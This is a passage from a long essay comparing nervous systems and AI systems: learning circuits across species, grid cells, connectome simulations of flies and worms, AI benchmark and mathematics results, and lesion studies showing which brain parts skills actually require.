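Several animals have a learning centre in which a modest number of inputs spread out over many more small cells, which then feed far fewer outputs. In the fruit fly's mushroom body, about 2,000 cells on each side of the brain receive signals, mostly about smells, from around 150 input neurons and pass them to 34 output neurons. The vertebrate cerebellum has a similar layout, in which the small cells are its billions of granule cells. Only a small fraction of the mushroom body's cells respond to any one smell, and many models of the cerebellum assume that a similarly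 small fraction of granule cells is active at any one time.

Such a layer can make similar inputs easier to tell apart. Suppose two smells share half of their active inputs, and each cell in the wide layer fires only if all four of its randomly chosen inputs are active. A cell that fires for one smell then has a (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent, chance of also firing for the other. This smaller overlap means the fly can learn to avoid one smell without avoiding the other. In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated that, with a limited amount of wiring, each cell should take only a few inputs. Real cells take about four in the cerebellum and about seven in the fly.

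The resemblance is probably due to convergence, since only vertebrates have a cerebellum. Shared ancestry is more plausible for the mushroom body and the pallium. In 2010 Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and colleagues reported that similar combinations of genes are active in the developing mushroom bodies of a marine worm and in the vertebrate pallium.

The octopus has its own version, the vertical lobe. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2023) traces the connections in a small piece of it using electron microscopy. About 1.8 million input fibres reach some 25 million cells, which converge on roughly 65,000 large output neurons. But nearly 90 per cent of the lobe's cells are simple cells that each receive input from just one fibre, so they can't combine inputs to tell similar patterns apart, as the cells in the example of the two smells do. A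 rarer type combines dozens to hundreds of inputs, and Bidel and colleagues suggest that it sharpens the lobe's output through inhibition.

So a wide layer that narrows again is probably useful for learning associations, while random mixing inside it seems optional. Byrnes's argument that later circuits must learn because their inputs are randomly mixed may hold for the fly and the cerebellum, but it is harder to apply to the octopus. Language models typically also widen their signal in each block, often fourfold, and narrow it again, but their developers chose this shape, so training didn't discover it.

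A learning centre also needs a signal about which associations are worth keeping. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. In flies, certain dopamine neurons respond to sugar and others to electric shock. If experimenters activate these neurons while a fly smells something, the fly later approaches or avoids that smell.

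Insects and mammals probably both inherited dopamine from a common ancestor, which may also have used it in learning. But in the fly's mushroom body, dopamine mostly weakens connections that are active when it is released, while in the mammalian striatum it often strengthens them. The evidence that neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward is also weaker in flies than in monkeys.

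Computers can also learn from errors in predicted reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed methods for this in the 1980s, before Schultz's recordings revealed a similar signal in monkeys. Sutton and Barto drew partly on psychologists' models of animal learning, so the match isn't fully independent. But the methods work on machines with no dopamine, so it's plausible that learning by trial and error requires such a signal and that dopamine is an inherited detail.

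### Artificial vision and the visual cortex

Brains and trained networks share no biological ancestry, but they can still resemble each other because the networks' designers borrowed ideas from brains. For example, the networks that transformed computer vision in 2012 used a convolutional layout, which goes back to a 1980 model inspired by the visual cortex of cats.

When these networks learned to label photographs, units in their earliest layer came to detect edges at particular angles, as many neurons in the mammalian visual cortex do. This part of the resemblance doesn't depend on the layout. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field got similar edge detectors from a program designed only to represent natural images with few active units, so the statistics of natural scenes and the need for a sparse code seem to be enough to produce them.

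The deeper layers are harder to interpret. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared networks with recordings from the part of a macaque's cortex that responds to objects. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better its units predicted the neurons' responses, although nobody had trained it to imitate neurons. Later work found that further gains in accuracy no longer reliably improved these predictions. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed such networks a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, the networks tended to label it an elephant, while people saw a cat. Two systems can evidently agree on what is in most photographs but use different features to decide.

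### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus. Each one fires at many spots, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor an animal moves over. The cells come in groups, called modules, whose members have the same pattern but shifted. Grid cells help with path integration, or keeping track of one's position from one's movements, and mice with disrupted grid cells are worse at it.

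Such a code needs few cells and is simple to update as an animal moves. Covering a corridor of 60 positions would take 60 place cells, which each fire at a single spot. Three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions need only 12 cells in total. One cell is active in each module at a time, which gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations, a different one for each position. Position 17 activates cells 2, 1 and 2, counting from zero. One step forward moves each module to its next cell, or back to its first if it was at its last, which gives 0, 2 and 3. This rule works at every position. An arbitrary code for 12 cells could distinguish up to 4,096 positions, but it might need a different rule for almost every step.

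In 2018, a DeepMind team led by Andrea Banino and another team, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, reported grid-like units in networks trained to track position. Many people took this as a sign that the task itself produces grid cells. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported grid-like behaviour even in networks for tasks that had nothing to do with space, though its navigation networks needed suitable training settings to show it.

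Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete then trained many more networks. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that most of the hundreds they tested developed no grid cells. The cells appeared only with particular settings, especially when the network had to reproduce artificial place cells with a ring of suppression around each firing spot. This target favours patterns with a certain spacing, so using it partly builds in the result. Ben Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered it twice.

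In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) accept much of the criticism, including that real place cells don't fit the special target well and that many of the more realistic targets produce no grid cells in that kind of model. But they argue that the wider literature now largely agrees on why grid cells exist. On this account, grid cells tend to emerge when a code has to distinguish positions precisely, support path integration and respect biological limits, such as firing rates that are low and can't be negative. Schaeffer later helped obtain several grid cell modules from a network with different training goals. Dorrell and Whittington helped develop the theory they favour, so their account of the consensus is not neutral.

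Even on this account, path integration doesn't require grid cells. Ordinary place cells are the best code when there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, and grid cells become better only when neurons are scarce. Grid cells therefore reflect a limit on neurons as well as the demands of the task. In some standard networks, units with striped firing patterns track movement along separate directions, and the network can keep track of its position without its grid-like units. In the brain, the evidence suggests that cells combining a grid pattern with a direction of travel do this tracking. No theory yet explains both these cells and the other main features of the grid system. The models also fail to predict the scattered firing spots that researchers have recorded in three-dimensional spaces.

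The striped units have a counterpart in animals. They form rings in which a bump of activity moves around as the network moves. Theorists proposed similar rings in the 1990s to explain how mammals keep track of which way they are facing, and experimenters later found one in the fruit fly. The ring is therefore more likely than the grid to be a common solution to tracking movement.

### Which features recur

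| Feature | Where it recurs | Capable systems without it |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that change with experience | Vertebrates, insects, octopuses, trained networks | No clear case |
| A signal that scores outcomes | Insects, mammals, AI trained by reward, perhaps octopuses | Networks that learn only to predict |
| Edge detectors in early vision | Mammals, trained vision networks | No clear case |
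| A ring that tracks heading or movement | Flies, probably mammals, some trained networks | Navigation software that stores coordinates |
| A wide layer that feeds far fewer outputs | Insects, vertebrates, octopuses, many language models | Networks with layers of equal width |
| Input, combining and output neurons in the pallium | Birds, reptiles and mammals, perhaps partly by inheritance | Octopuses, AI systems |
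| Grid cells | Mammals, networks with suitable constraints | Networks that track position in other ways |
| Dopamine as the teaching chemical | Insects and mammals, probably by inheritance | AI systems |
| Neurons | Possibly two origins | AI systems |
| Most neurons in one central brain | Vertebrates, many insects | Octopuses |
| A six-layered neocortex | Mammals only | Ravens, parrots, octopuses, AI systems |

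## What small nervous systems and AI systems do without

One system that performs a task without a particular feature of the human brain is enough to show that the task doesn't require that feature. Worms find food without a cortex, so finding food doesn't require one, though other tasks, such as chess, might. When a system lacks a feature and fails at a task, the missing feature isn't necessarily the reason. Worms can't play chess, but they lack so many features of the human brain that we can't tell from their failure which ones chess requires.

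### Animals with few neurons or none

Placozoans, flat sea animals about a millimetre across, have no neurons. The best known, *Trichoplax*, glides on beating hairs called cilia and eats algae. *Coordinated Feeding Behavior in Trichoplax, an Animal without Synapses* (Smith, Pivovarova and Reese, 2015) describes how it feeds. When the animal reaches a patch of algae, its cilia stop beating and it halts. Cells of one of its six types then release granules that burst the algae, but only the cells close to algae release them. The animal waits while it takes in the contents, then glides on.

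Chemical signals seem to coordinate the behavior of *Trichoplax*. Senatore, Reese and Smith (2017), in *Neuropeptidergic integration of behavior in Trichoplax adhaerens, an animal without synapses*, found that certain peptides (short chains of amino acids) stop its cilia from beating, as happens naturally when it pauses to feed. The cells that appear to release them make up only 4 per cent of the layer on the animal's underside. According to *Placozoan secretory cell types implicated in feeding*, another peptide makes the whole animal contract within a minute, and a third makes it spread out after seven minutes or more. Nikitin, Romanova and colleagues (2023), in *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans*, add glutamate and GABA to these signals, both of which also carry signals across synapses in our brains.

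Chemicals diffuse slowly over long distances. A molecule with diffusion rate *D* takes roughly *x*²/2*D* to travel a distance *x*. A molecule that diffuses a hundredth of a millimetre in a tenth of a second needs about 17 minutes to travel a millimetre and nearly four months to travel ten centimetres. Coordinated behaviour doesn't require neurons, but quick coordination across a large body requires something faster than diffusion, such as axons.

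The worm *C. elegans* uses its 302 neurons to approach some chemicals, avoid others and mate (*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*). It can also learn associations. Its short-term memories last minutes and its longest about a day, according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*. Worms also weigh effort against reward. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, worms choosing between easy and difficult food valued the difficult food less, much as economic models predict.

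That last ability breaks down in worms with faulty dopamine signalling, as it does in rodents. Worms also have states of arousal, which affect how they forage. Scheer and Bargmann (2023), in *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that worms tend to leave a patch of food during a restless, roaming state and rarely during a quiet one. So an animal with a tiny fraction of our neurons can still have dopamine and arousal states. Perhaps any animal that forages needs something like them, or perhaps worms just inherited them.

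Parasitic wasps show how far evolution can shrink a brain that still has to control flight. *Trichogramma evanescens* lays its eggs inside the eggs of butterflies and moths. The smallest adults are 0.3 millimetres long, with brains almost 2,500 times smaller than a honeybee's. They still fly, tell colours and smells apart, hitch rides on butterflies that are about to lay, and learn which colours and smells go with suitable eggs. In *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains*, van der Woude and Smid (2017) stained the brains of these wasps and found that the smallest had as many neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (a related chemical) as sisters up to three times their length, though the cells were smaller.

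*Megaphragma*, another tiny wasp, has about 7,400 neurons, and in the adult most of them lack a nucleus, the compartment that holds a cell's DNA. *Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons* (Polilov, Hakimi and Makarova, 2023) reports the same loss in wasps of a different family, so it has evolved at least twice. The neurons have nuclei while the brain forms in the pupa, but then the nuclei and the cell bodies around them dissolve, leaving 95 to 97 per cent of the adult's brain cells with only their fibres.

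Small size alone doesn't force this on an insect. *Structure of the Brain of the Smallest Coleoptera* describes a beetle with about 9,500 brain cells, which seem to have kept their nuclei, in a brain of 0.045 nanolitres. The brain of one species of *Megaphragma* has nearly the same volume, 0.041 nanolitres. Polilov and colleagues point out that some miniature insects make room by having part of the brain in the thorax, which a wasp with a narrow, mobile neck can't do.

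A neuron evidently needs a nucleus to grow, but not to carry signals during the few days that an adult *Megaphragma* wasp lives. Someone who had studied only ordinary insects would have concluded that a working neuron needs one too. The wasps don't show that a neuron could work for years without a nucleus, or store memories for weeks, which in other animals seems to depend on switching genes on.

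Honeybees have about a million neurons, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the human number. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed bees a colour at the entrance to a maze and rewarded them for choosing the same colour inside. The bees then matched patterns of lines without having been trained on them, so they seem to have learned a rule about sameness. In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues moved bees to an unexpected place and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have been correct from where they were caught, then searched, and then many flew straight to the hive or a feeder. Researchers still argue about whether this requires a mental map, but this kind of matching and route-finding doesn't require most of the neurons a human has.

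### Running a fly's brain from its wiring diagram

Small brains are also useful for testing how much biological detail a behaviour depends on. Researchers can now simulate a small brain from its connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them, and leave out nearly everything else.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for the brain of the fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Besides the wiring, they used a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, which indicates whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Every neuron in the model obeys the same rule. Its voltage *v* rests at −52 millivolts and changes according to

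20 d*v*/d*t* = −(*v* + 52) + *g*,

where *t* is the time in milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons. When *v* passes −45, the neuron fires and *v* drops back to −52. A spike that arrives through *n* synapses adds 0.275*n* to *g*, or subtracts it if the sender is inhibitory, and *g* then fades over about five milliseconds. Because *v* responds sluggishly, one spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Weaker connections have an effect only when several spikes come close together. The team had just one number to choose, the 0.275, and took the rest from earlier work.

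A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

The team then activated 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, both in the model and, with light, in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger MN9, and 10 of them did make flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types predicted to do nothing, 4 had an effect. That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, compared with 92 for always predicting "nothing". The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 types that had an effect. It also contradicted researchers' view that one class of taste neuron, Ir94e, helped attract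 flies to salt. In the model these neurons suppressed MN9, though only partly when the sugar signal was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both results. Overall, 91 per cent of 164 testable predictions were correct, or 84 per cent excluding those 106.

Some of the failures have an identifiable cause. Neurons in the model fire only when something excites them, so a neuron that works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron has no activity to suppress. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, signaling peptides that can drift well beyond a synapse. When they blocked neuropeptide processing in these cells, feeding suffered as if they had silenced the cells.

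The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the variety of their ion channels and all the glia. A living fly needs these, but the outline of its feeding and grooming reflexes evidently doesn't depend on their details. This is what one would expect from Kim's argument about drift.

Later work put simulated fly brains into simulated bodies, with results that are easy to overrate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. Its brain is the model from Shiu and colleagues. However, only a few of the brain's neurons steer the body, through controllers that had already learned to imitate a walking fly, and visual input has little effect on the fly's behaviour. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports a response from Bing Wen Brunton's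 team at the University of Washington. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got the body to walk. Since this worked with a worm's connectome, a walking fly is poor evidence that its simulated brain is right. Eon Systems itself warns against taking its fly as proof that structure alone is enough.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by training no part of the link between brain and body. They used a newer connectome, from *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, that includes the nerve cord that controls the legs. They kept the earlier model's settings and tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. Seven passed outright. A pathway generally worked if it supplied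 at least about 2 per cent of its target's input. The escape circuit failed at its last step, where a real fly has an electrical junction that the connectome doesn't record. It worked once the team added the junction by hand.

In a simulated body, the fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When the team rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18 per cent. A hand-written rule decides which way the fly turns by comparing the smell on its left and right. The network gives that rule a single number, for how attractive the smell is. In a simpler arena with three sources, the rewired fly reached an average of 0.1 sources, and 2.55 when the team fixed the number at a suitable value. The real wiring matters because it produces that number, which is a much simpler task than navigation.

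The team also had to cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength before the simulated fly learned to connect a smell with punishment. In real flies, 5 to 10 per cent of the small cells in the mushroom body's wide layer respond to a smell. Before the cut, 68 per cent responded in the simulation, and many fired with no smell at all, so a simulated fly that received a punishment signal without the smell still came to avoid the smell.

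### Where the worm's wiring diagram fell short

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, but for decades it was a disappointing guide to what the worm's neurons do. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring predicts neurons' responses to one another. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and in 1,310 pairs the second neuron reliably responded to the first. They then predicted the size of each response from the wiring. The predictions helped somewhat in telling strong responses from weak ones, but guessing the average for every pair would have estimated the sizes more accurately.

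The wiring diagram is an imperfect guide partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, which can carry signals between neurons that aren't wired together. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. Three responded strongly even though the wiring diagram predicted no response. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those three responses shrank or vanished, and the wiring diagram predicted responses across the whole network somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since provided a draft map of neuropeptide signalling, which shows a dense network. However, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that no approach to simulating the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

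The main problem may be unknown connection strengths rather than missing chemistry, though. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that allows signals only where the worm has synapses, but gets the strength of each connection from recordings of living worms. When tested on other worms, its predictions reached 92 per cent of the limit set by how reproducible the responses are. The model did much worse with a shuffled wiring diagram, and adding extra connections to the real one didn't help. This suggests that the diagram already had the right connections, and that biologists lacked the strength of each one and whether it excites or inhibits.

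The two findings are hard to reconcile completely. Randi and colleagues also tried fitting the strengths, with a different model, and agreement stayed poor. The fitted strengths in the newer model may include some effects of neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues also held their worms still, and neuropeptides probably matter more in a freely moving worm that gets hungry or alarmed. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* presents another model, which captures the switching between forward and backward movement better than its predecessors but misses subtler responses. *Connectomes* notes that such a simulation copies the wiring in one assumed state, whereas a living brain keeps changing its state.

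An animal whose needs change has to respond differently to the same smell when it is hungry and when it is full. Worms rely partly on neuropeptides for this. An artificial network can get the same flexibility from one more input that represents hunger, so the worm's use of neuropeptides doesn't show that intelligence requires them.

### What AI does without a living brain

On 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. It constructed spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere (GeekRadar, December 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*). A proof-checking program has confirmed the main result. Earlier in the year, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim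 in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

AI systems can now do research mathematics, which is about as demanding as purely intellectual work gets, so such work doesn't require neurons, a cortex, hormones or a living body. It also doesn't require sleep, at least while a system is working. But most models don't learn anything lasting as they work, so we can't tell from them whether continual learning needs sleep.

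The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test that uses more ordinary work. AI agents are given freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

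The models still fall short of good professionals on much of what they try. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and analysis (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

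Good judgement may need something only brains have, perhaps a body with something at stake, but these weaknesses are poor evidence for that. In October 2025 someone could have made the same argument about the 97.5 per cent of freelance projects that the best agent failed. About thirteen months later, models could do a large share of them without having been given a body or hormones. Something biological might fix the remaining failures, or more training might, as it fixed the earlier ones.

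A better argument for the brain is that it learns from far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion fragments of text, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since they learn far more facts and languages than any child, while children also learn by looking and touching and start with a brain shaped by evolution.

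The gap is much smaller once training is over. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player must work out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent, and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. A trained model can therefore pick up a new game about as efficiently as a person. But as far as the public figures show, it can't yet become that capable from only as many words as a child encounters.

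Kokotajlo doubted that slow learning would hold AI back, and AI has become very capable despite needing more experience to learn than humans do. Its success shows that proving theorems doesn't require the brain's peculiarities, but learning to prove them from one human lifetime of experience may still require some of those peculiarities.

### Borrowing from human brains

Language models learn from text written by people who slept, had bodies and felt afraid. A critic can therefore object that AI hasn't done without these things, because it depends on them indirectly through that text.

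Historically, this is correct. Without human brains there would have been no text, and nobody knows whether a world without sleep or emotion could ever have produced mathematics. But others may be able to use a discovery without the features people needed to make it. A student can learn calculus without whatever drove Newton to work it out. The new proofs also rely heavily on methods in the borrowed text, but the text didn't contain the proofs themselves.

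Some AI systems have relied much less on human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and no human games, learned by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing program in each game. So a program can reach expert play without studying human players. Board games suit this method unusually well, because the rules are exact and a program can play millions of games, each with a clear result. No comparable system has learned to write a contract or run a laboratory without human examples.

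The objection is stronger when the borrowed product might include the feature itself. Representing fear and anger helps predict what a frightened or angry person will write next, and language models do contain representations of emotions. Their success therefore can't show that a system with nothing like emotion would do as well. The objection is weaker for sleep, because learning to predict text about people sleeping doesn't make a program stop taking input for eight hours a night. A fair test of whether emotion is necessary would need either a system trained on data without any trace of human feeling or a language model in which researchers had disabled whatever it had learned about emotion.

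## What brain damage and variation between circuits show

One way to test whether a brain needs a part is to see what happens when that part is damaged or missing. Neuroscientists call such damage a lesion, whether a stroke, a surgeon or an experimenter caused it.

A lesion can show whether a particular brain now needs the damaged part for the behaviour being tested. A brain that no longer needs the part may still have needed it to learn that behaviour or to develop normally, just as a stone arch stands without the wooden frame that builders needed to construct it. If a lesion does reveal a dependence, that dependence may be an accident of history, like those that constructive neutral evolution produces.

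### People with large parts of the brain missing

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six people in their twenties and early thirties who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and eleven years. On scales where the average is 100, they scored between 91 and 118 for verbal comprehension and between 72 and 95 for perceptual organisation. The two who had lost the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people, scored 101 and 109 for verbal comprehension.

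The team scanned the six at rest and recorded which patches of cortex became more and less active together. In healthy people, these patches form a standard set of networks. The single hemispheres had the same networks, and the links within each network were about as strong as in a comparison group of 1,482 people. The links between networks were unusually strong, and in four of the six they were stronger on average than in 95 per cent of the comparison group. These stronger links might compensate for the missing hemisphere, but the patients with more typical links seemed to have fewer difficulties, and six people are too few to settle the question.

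The team had chosen people who were doing well. The operation usually leaves weakness on one side of the body and blindness in half the visual field, and Kliemann says in Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections* that the patients "have challenges". The healthy hemisphere may also have been taking over from the diseased one for years before surgery. An early start isn't always necessary, though. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a man who lost the use of most of one hemisphere after a massive stroke in adulthood. Six years later he was functioning well, and the links between all seven networks examined were stronger than in healthy people.

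So a human mind doesn't need two hemispheres. But each hemisphere has its own version of most structures, including the visual cortex and hippocampus, so these patients were mostly missing one of a pair, and their cases don't show that a person could do without both.

In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a woman in China who was born without a cerebellum, the structure that contains about 80 per cent of the human brain's neurons, according to a 2009 count. She had come to hospital at the age of 24 with dizziness and nausea, and scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked until she was seven or spoken clearly until she was six. Her gait was still unsteady and her speech slightly slurred, but she was married and had a daughter. People can evidently walk and talk without a cerebellum, though they may well need one to learn these skills at the usual age and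 perform them smoothly.

People often exaggerate the case of a French civil servant, which Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in *The Lancet* in 2007. He was 44, married with two children, and went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. As a baby he had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the cavities of the brain, and doctors fitted a tube to drain it. Scans showed that the cavities were enormous and the brain was pressed into a thin layer against the skull. His IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95 per cent of people.

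His scans show how much space the brain tissue took up, not how many neurons it contained. Fluid that builds up over decades can squeeze and stretch tissue without destroying all of it, so the scans don't support popular accounts that he lived a normal life with 90 per cent of his brain missing. Kliemann and colleagues cite him as an example of remarkably intact thinking. That seems generous for an IQ of 75, though nobody knows what his IQ would have been without the fluid build-up. The case does show that someone can hold a job and raise a family with a severely distorted brain.

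Slow damage often does less harm than sudden damage. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (Frisch, 2014) notes that the first sign of a slow-growing brain tumour can be a seizure rather than a loss of mental ability, even when the tumour is several centimetres across.

### Needed for learning but not for performing

The clearest evidence that a brain can need a part to learn a skill but not to perform it comes from rats. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Learning this took each rat 10,000 to 15,000 attempts, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Each rat filled the gap with its own routine, such as scratching the wall. The team then destroyed the rats' motor cortex, which most researchers had assumed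 controlled such skills. On their first day back, the rats went through the same routines as before.

Other rats lost their motor cortex before training. Slides from a talk by Ölveczky (2015), who led the research, compare 11 of these rats with 15 intact ones. The lesioned rats pressed the lever normally at first, but their timing stayed erratic through months of training and they never learned the task.

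Ölveczky compares the motor cortex to a tutor that trains older circuits beneath it until they can work without it. Those circuits probably include part of the striatum. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* reports that rats can't learn the movements for this lever task without one region of the striatum. Byrnes counts the striatum as part of the brain's Learning Subsystem, so the result doesn't mean that inherited reflexes took over the skill.

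A researcher who tested only trained rats would have concluded that the motor cortex had nothing to do with the skill, while one who tested only untrained rats might have concluded that the motor cortex performs the skill.

The effect of the damage also depends on the kind of skill. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, gave rats three levers to press in a set order. Six rats practised a single order until it was automatic, and five of them soon regained their earlier performance after losing their motor cortex. Seven others had to follow lights that showed the order, or repeat from memory an order the lights had recently shown. After the same lesion, these rats did no better than chance, about one correct sequence in twelve, and a month of further training didn't restore their performance. They could still press single levers, so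 clumsiness alone doesn't explain their failure.

When rats practised one automatic sequence of lever presses alongside sequences that kept changing, they came to need the motor cortex even for the automatic one. Mizes and colleagues suggest that the lower circuits can take over a sequence only if each step reliably predicts the next. If a rat practises only one sequence, the left lever might always follow the right one, but if it also does the flexible task, any lever can follow any other. A simple network model behaved the same way. So whether a rat needs its motor cortex for a movement depends partly on what else it has been practising.

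The effects of damage also depend on the species. *A robust role for motor cortex* notes that damage to the motor cortex often leaves people with permanent weakness or paralysis, whereas monkeys regain the ability to walk, climb and reach, and permanently lose mainly fine control of their fingers. In most other mammals the lasting effects are slight. Since rats can walk without a motor cortex, humans must depend on it for walking because of how the human brain is organised, not because walking itself requires it.

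### How lesions mislead

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* that switching off a brain area for a few minutes or hours can make it look essential when it isn't. Researchers often do this instead of destroying the area, and it seems a cleaner test because the brain has less time to reorganise.

The researchers injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The rats became much worse at the 700-millisecond task, even though other rats had managed it without a motor cortex. The team had found this discrepancy by chance. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, so the researchers destroyed the area completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat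 performed the task correctly.

The team worked out the reason in zebra finches. A small area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which generates the timing of the bird's song. When the researchers silenced Nif, the birds' songs came to resemble the babbling of a young finch. When they destroyed Nif, the birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Recordings showed that HVC became much less active just after the loss of Nif and recovered over the following hours and days.

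HVC can evidently produce the song's timing without Nif, but its neurons are adjusted to receiving Nif's signals. Suppose, with invented figures, that an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and that it normally gets 8 from its neighbours and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8 and doesn't fire. If it gradually becomes more sensitive, so that 7 units are enough, it fires again. The team built a model of HVC that recovered in this way. If a behaviour fails when a circuit is suddenly silenced, the failure may therefore show only that other circuits had adjusted to receiving the silenced circuit's signals.

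Recovery can also mislead. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the lost area was never directly involved, or because another area has taken over. The finches and the lever-pressing rats recovered without practice, which favours the first explanation. The evidence is less clear for mice that used their whiskers to detect a pole. After losing the patch of cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, they did badly for a day, then returned to their original success rate of 75 per cent, according to Technology Networks' *The Brain Bounces Back*. They recovered only after trying the task again, so another area probably had to learn the job. But mice that lost the cortex before any training learned the task normally, whereas the rats without a motor cortex couldn't learn theirs.

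Even perfectly precise lesions can mislead a researcher about how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early Apple and Atari computers and that engineers understand completely. They simulated it transistor by transistor and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. Then they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the games still ran. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 affected only one or two games.

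The chip has no part devoted to Donkey Kong. The games are different programs running on the same hardware, and each transistor does something much more basic, such as helping to add two numbers. But a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of those 385 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Many of the 1,565 presumably serve operations that the games didn't use during the test, so it would be equally wrong to regard them as junk.

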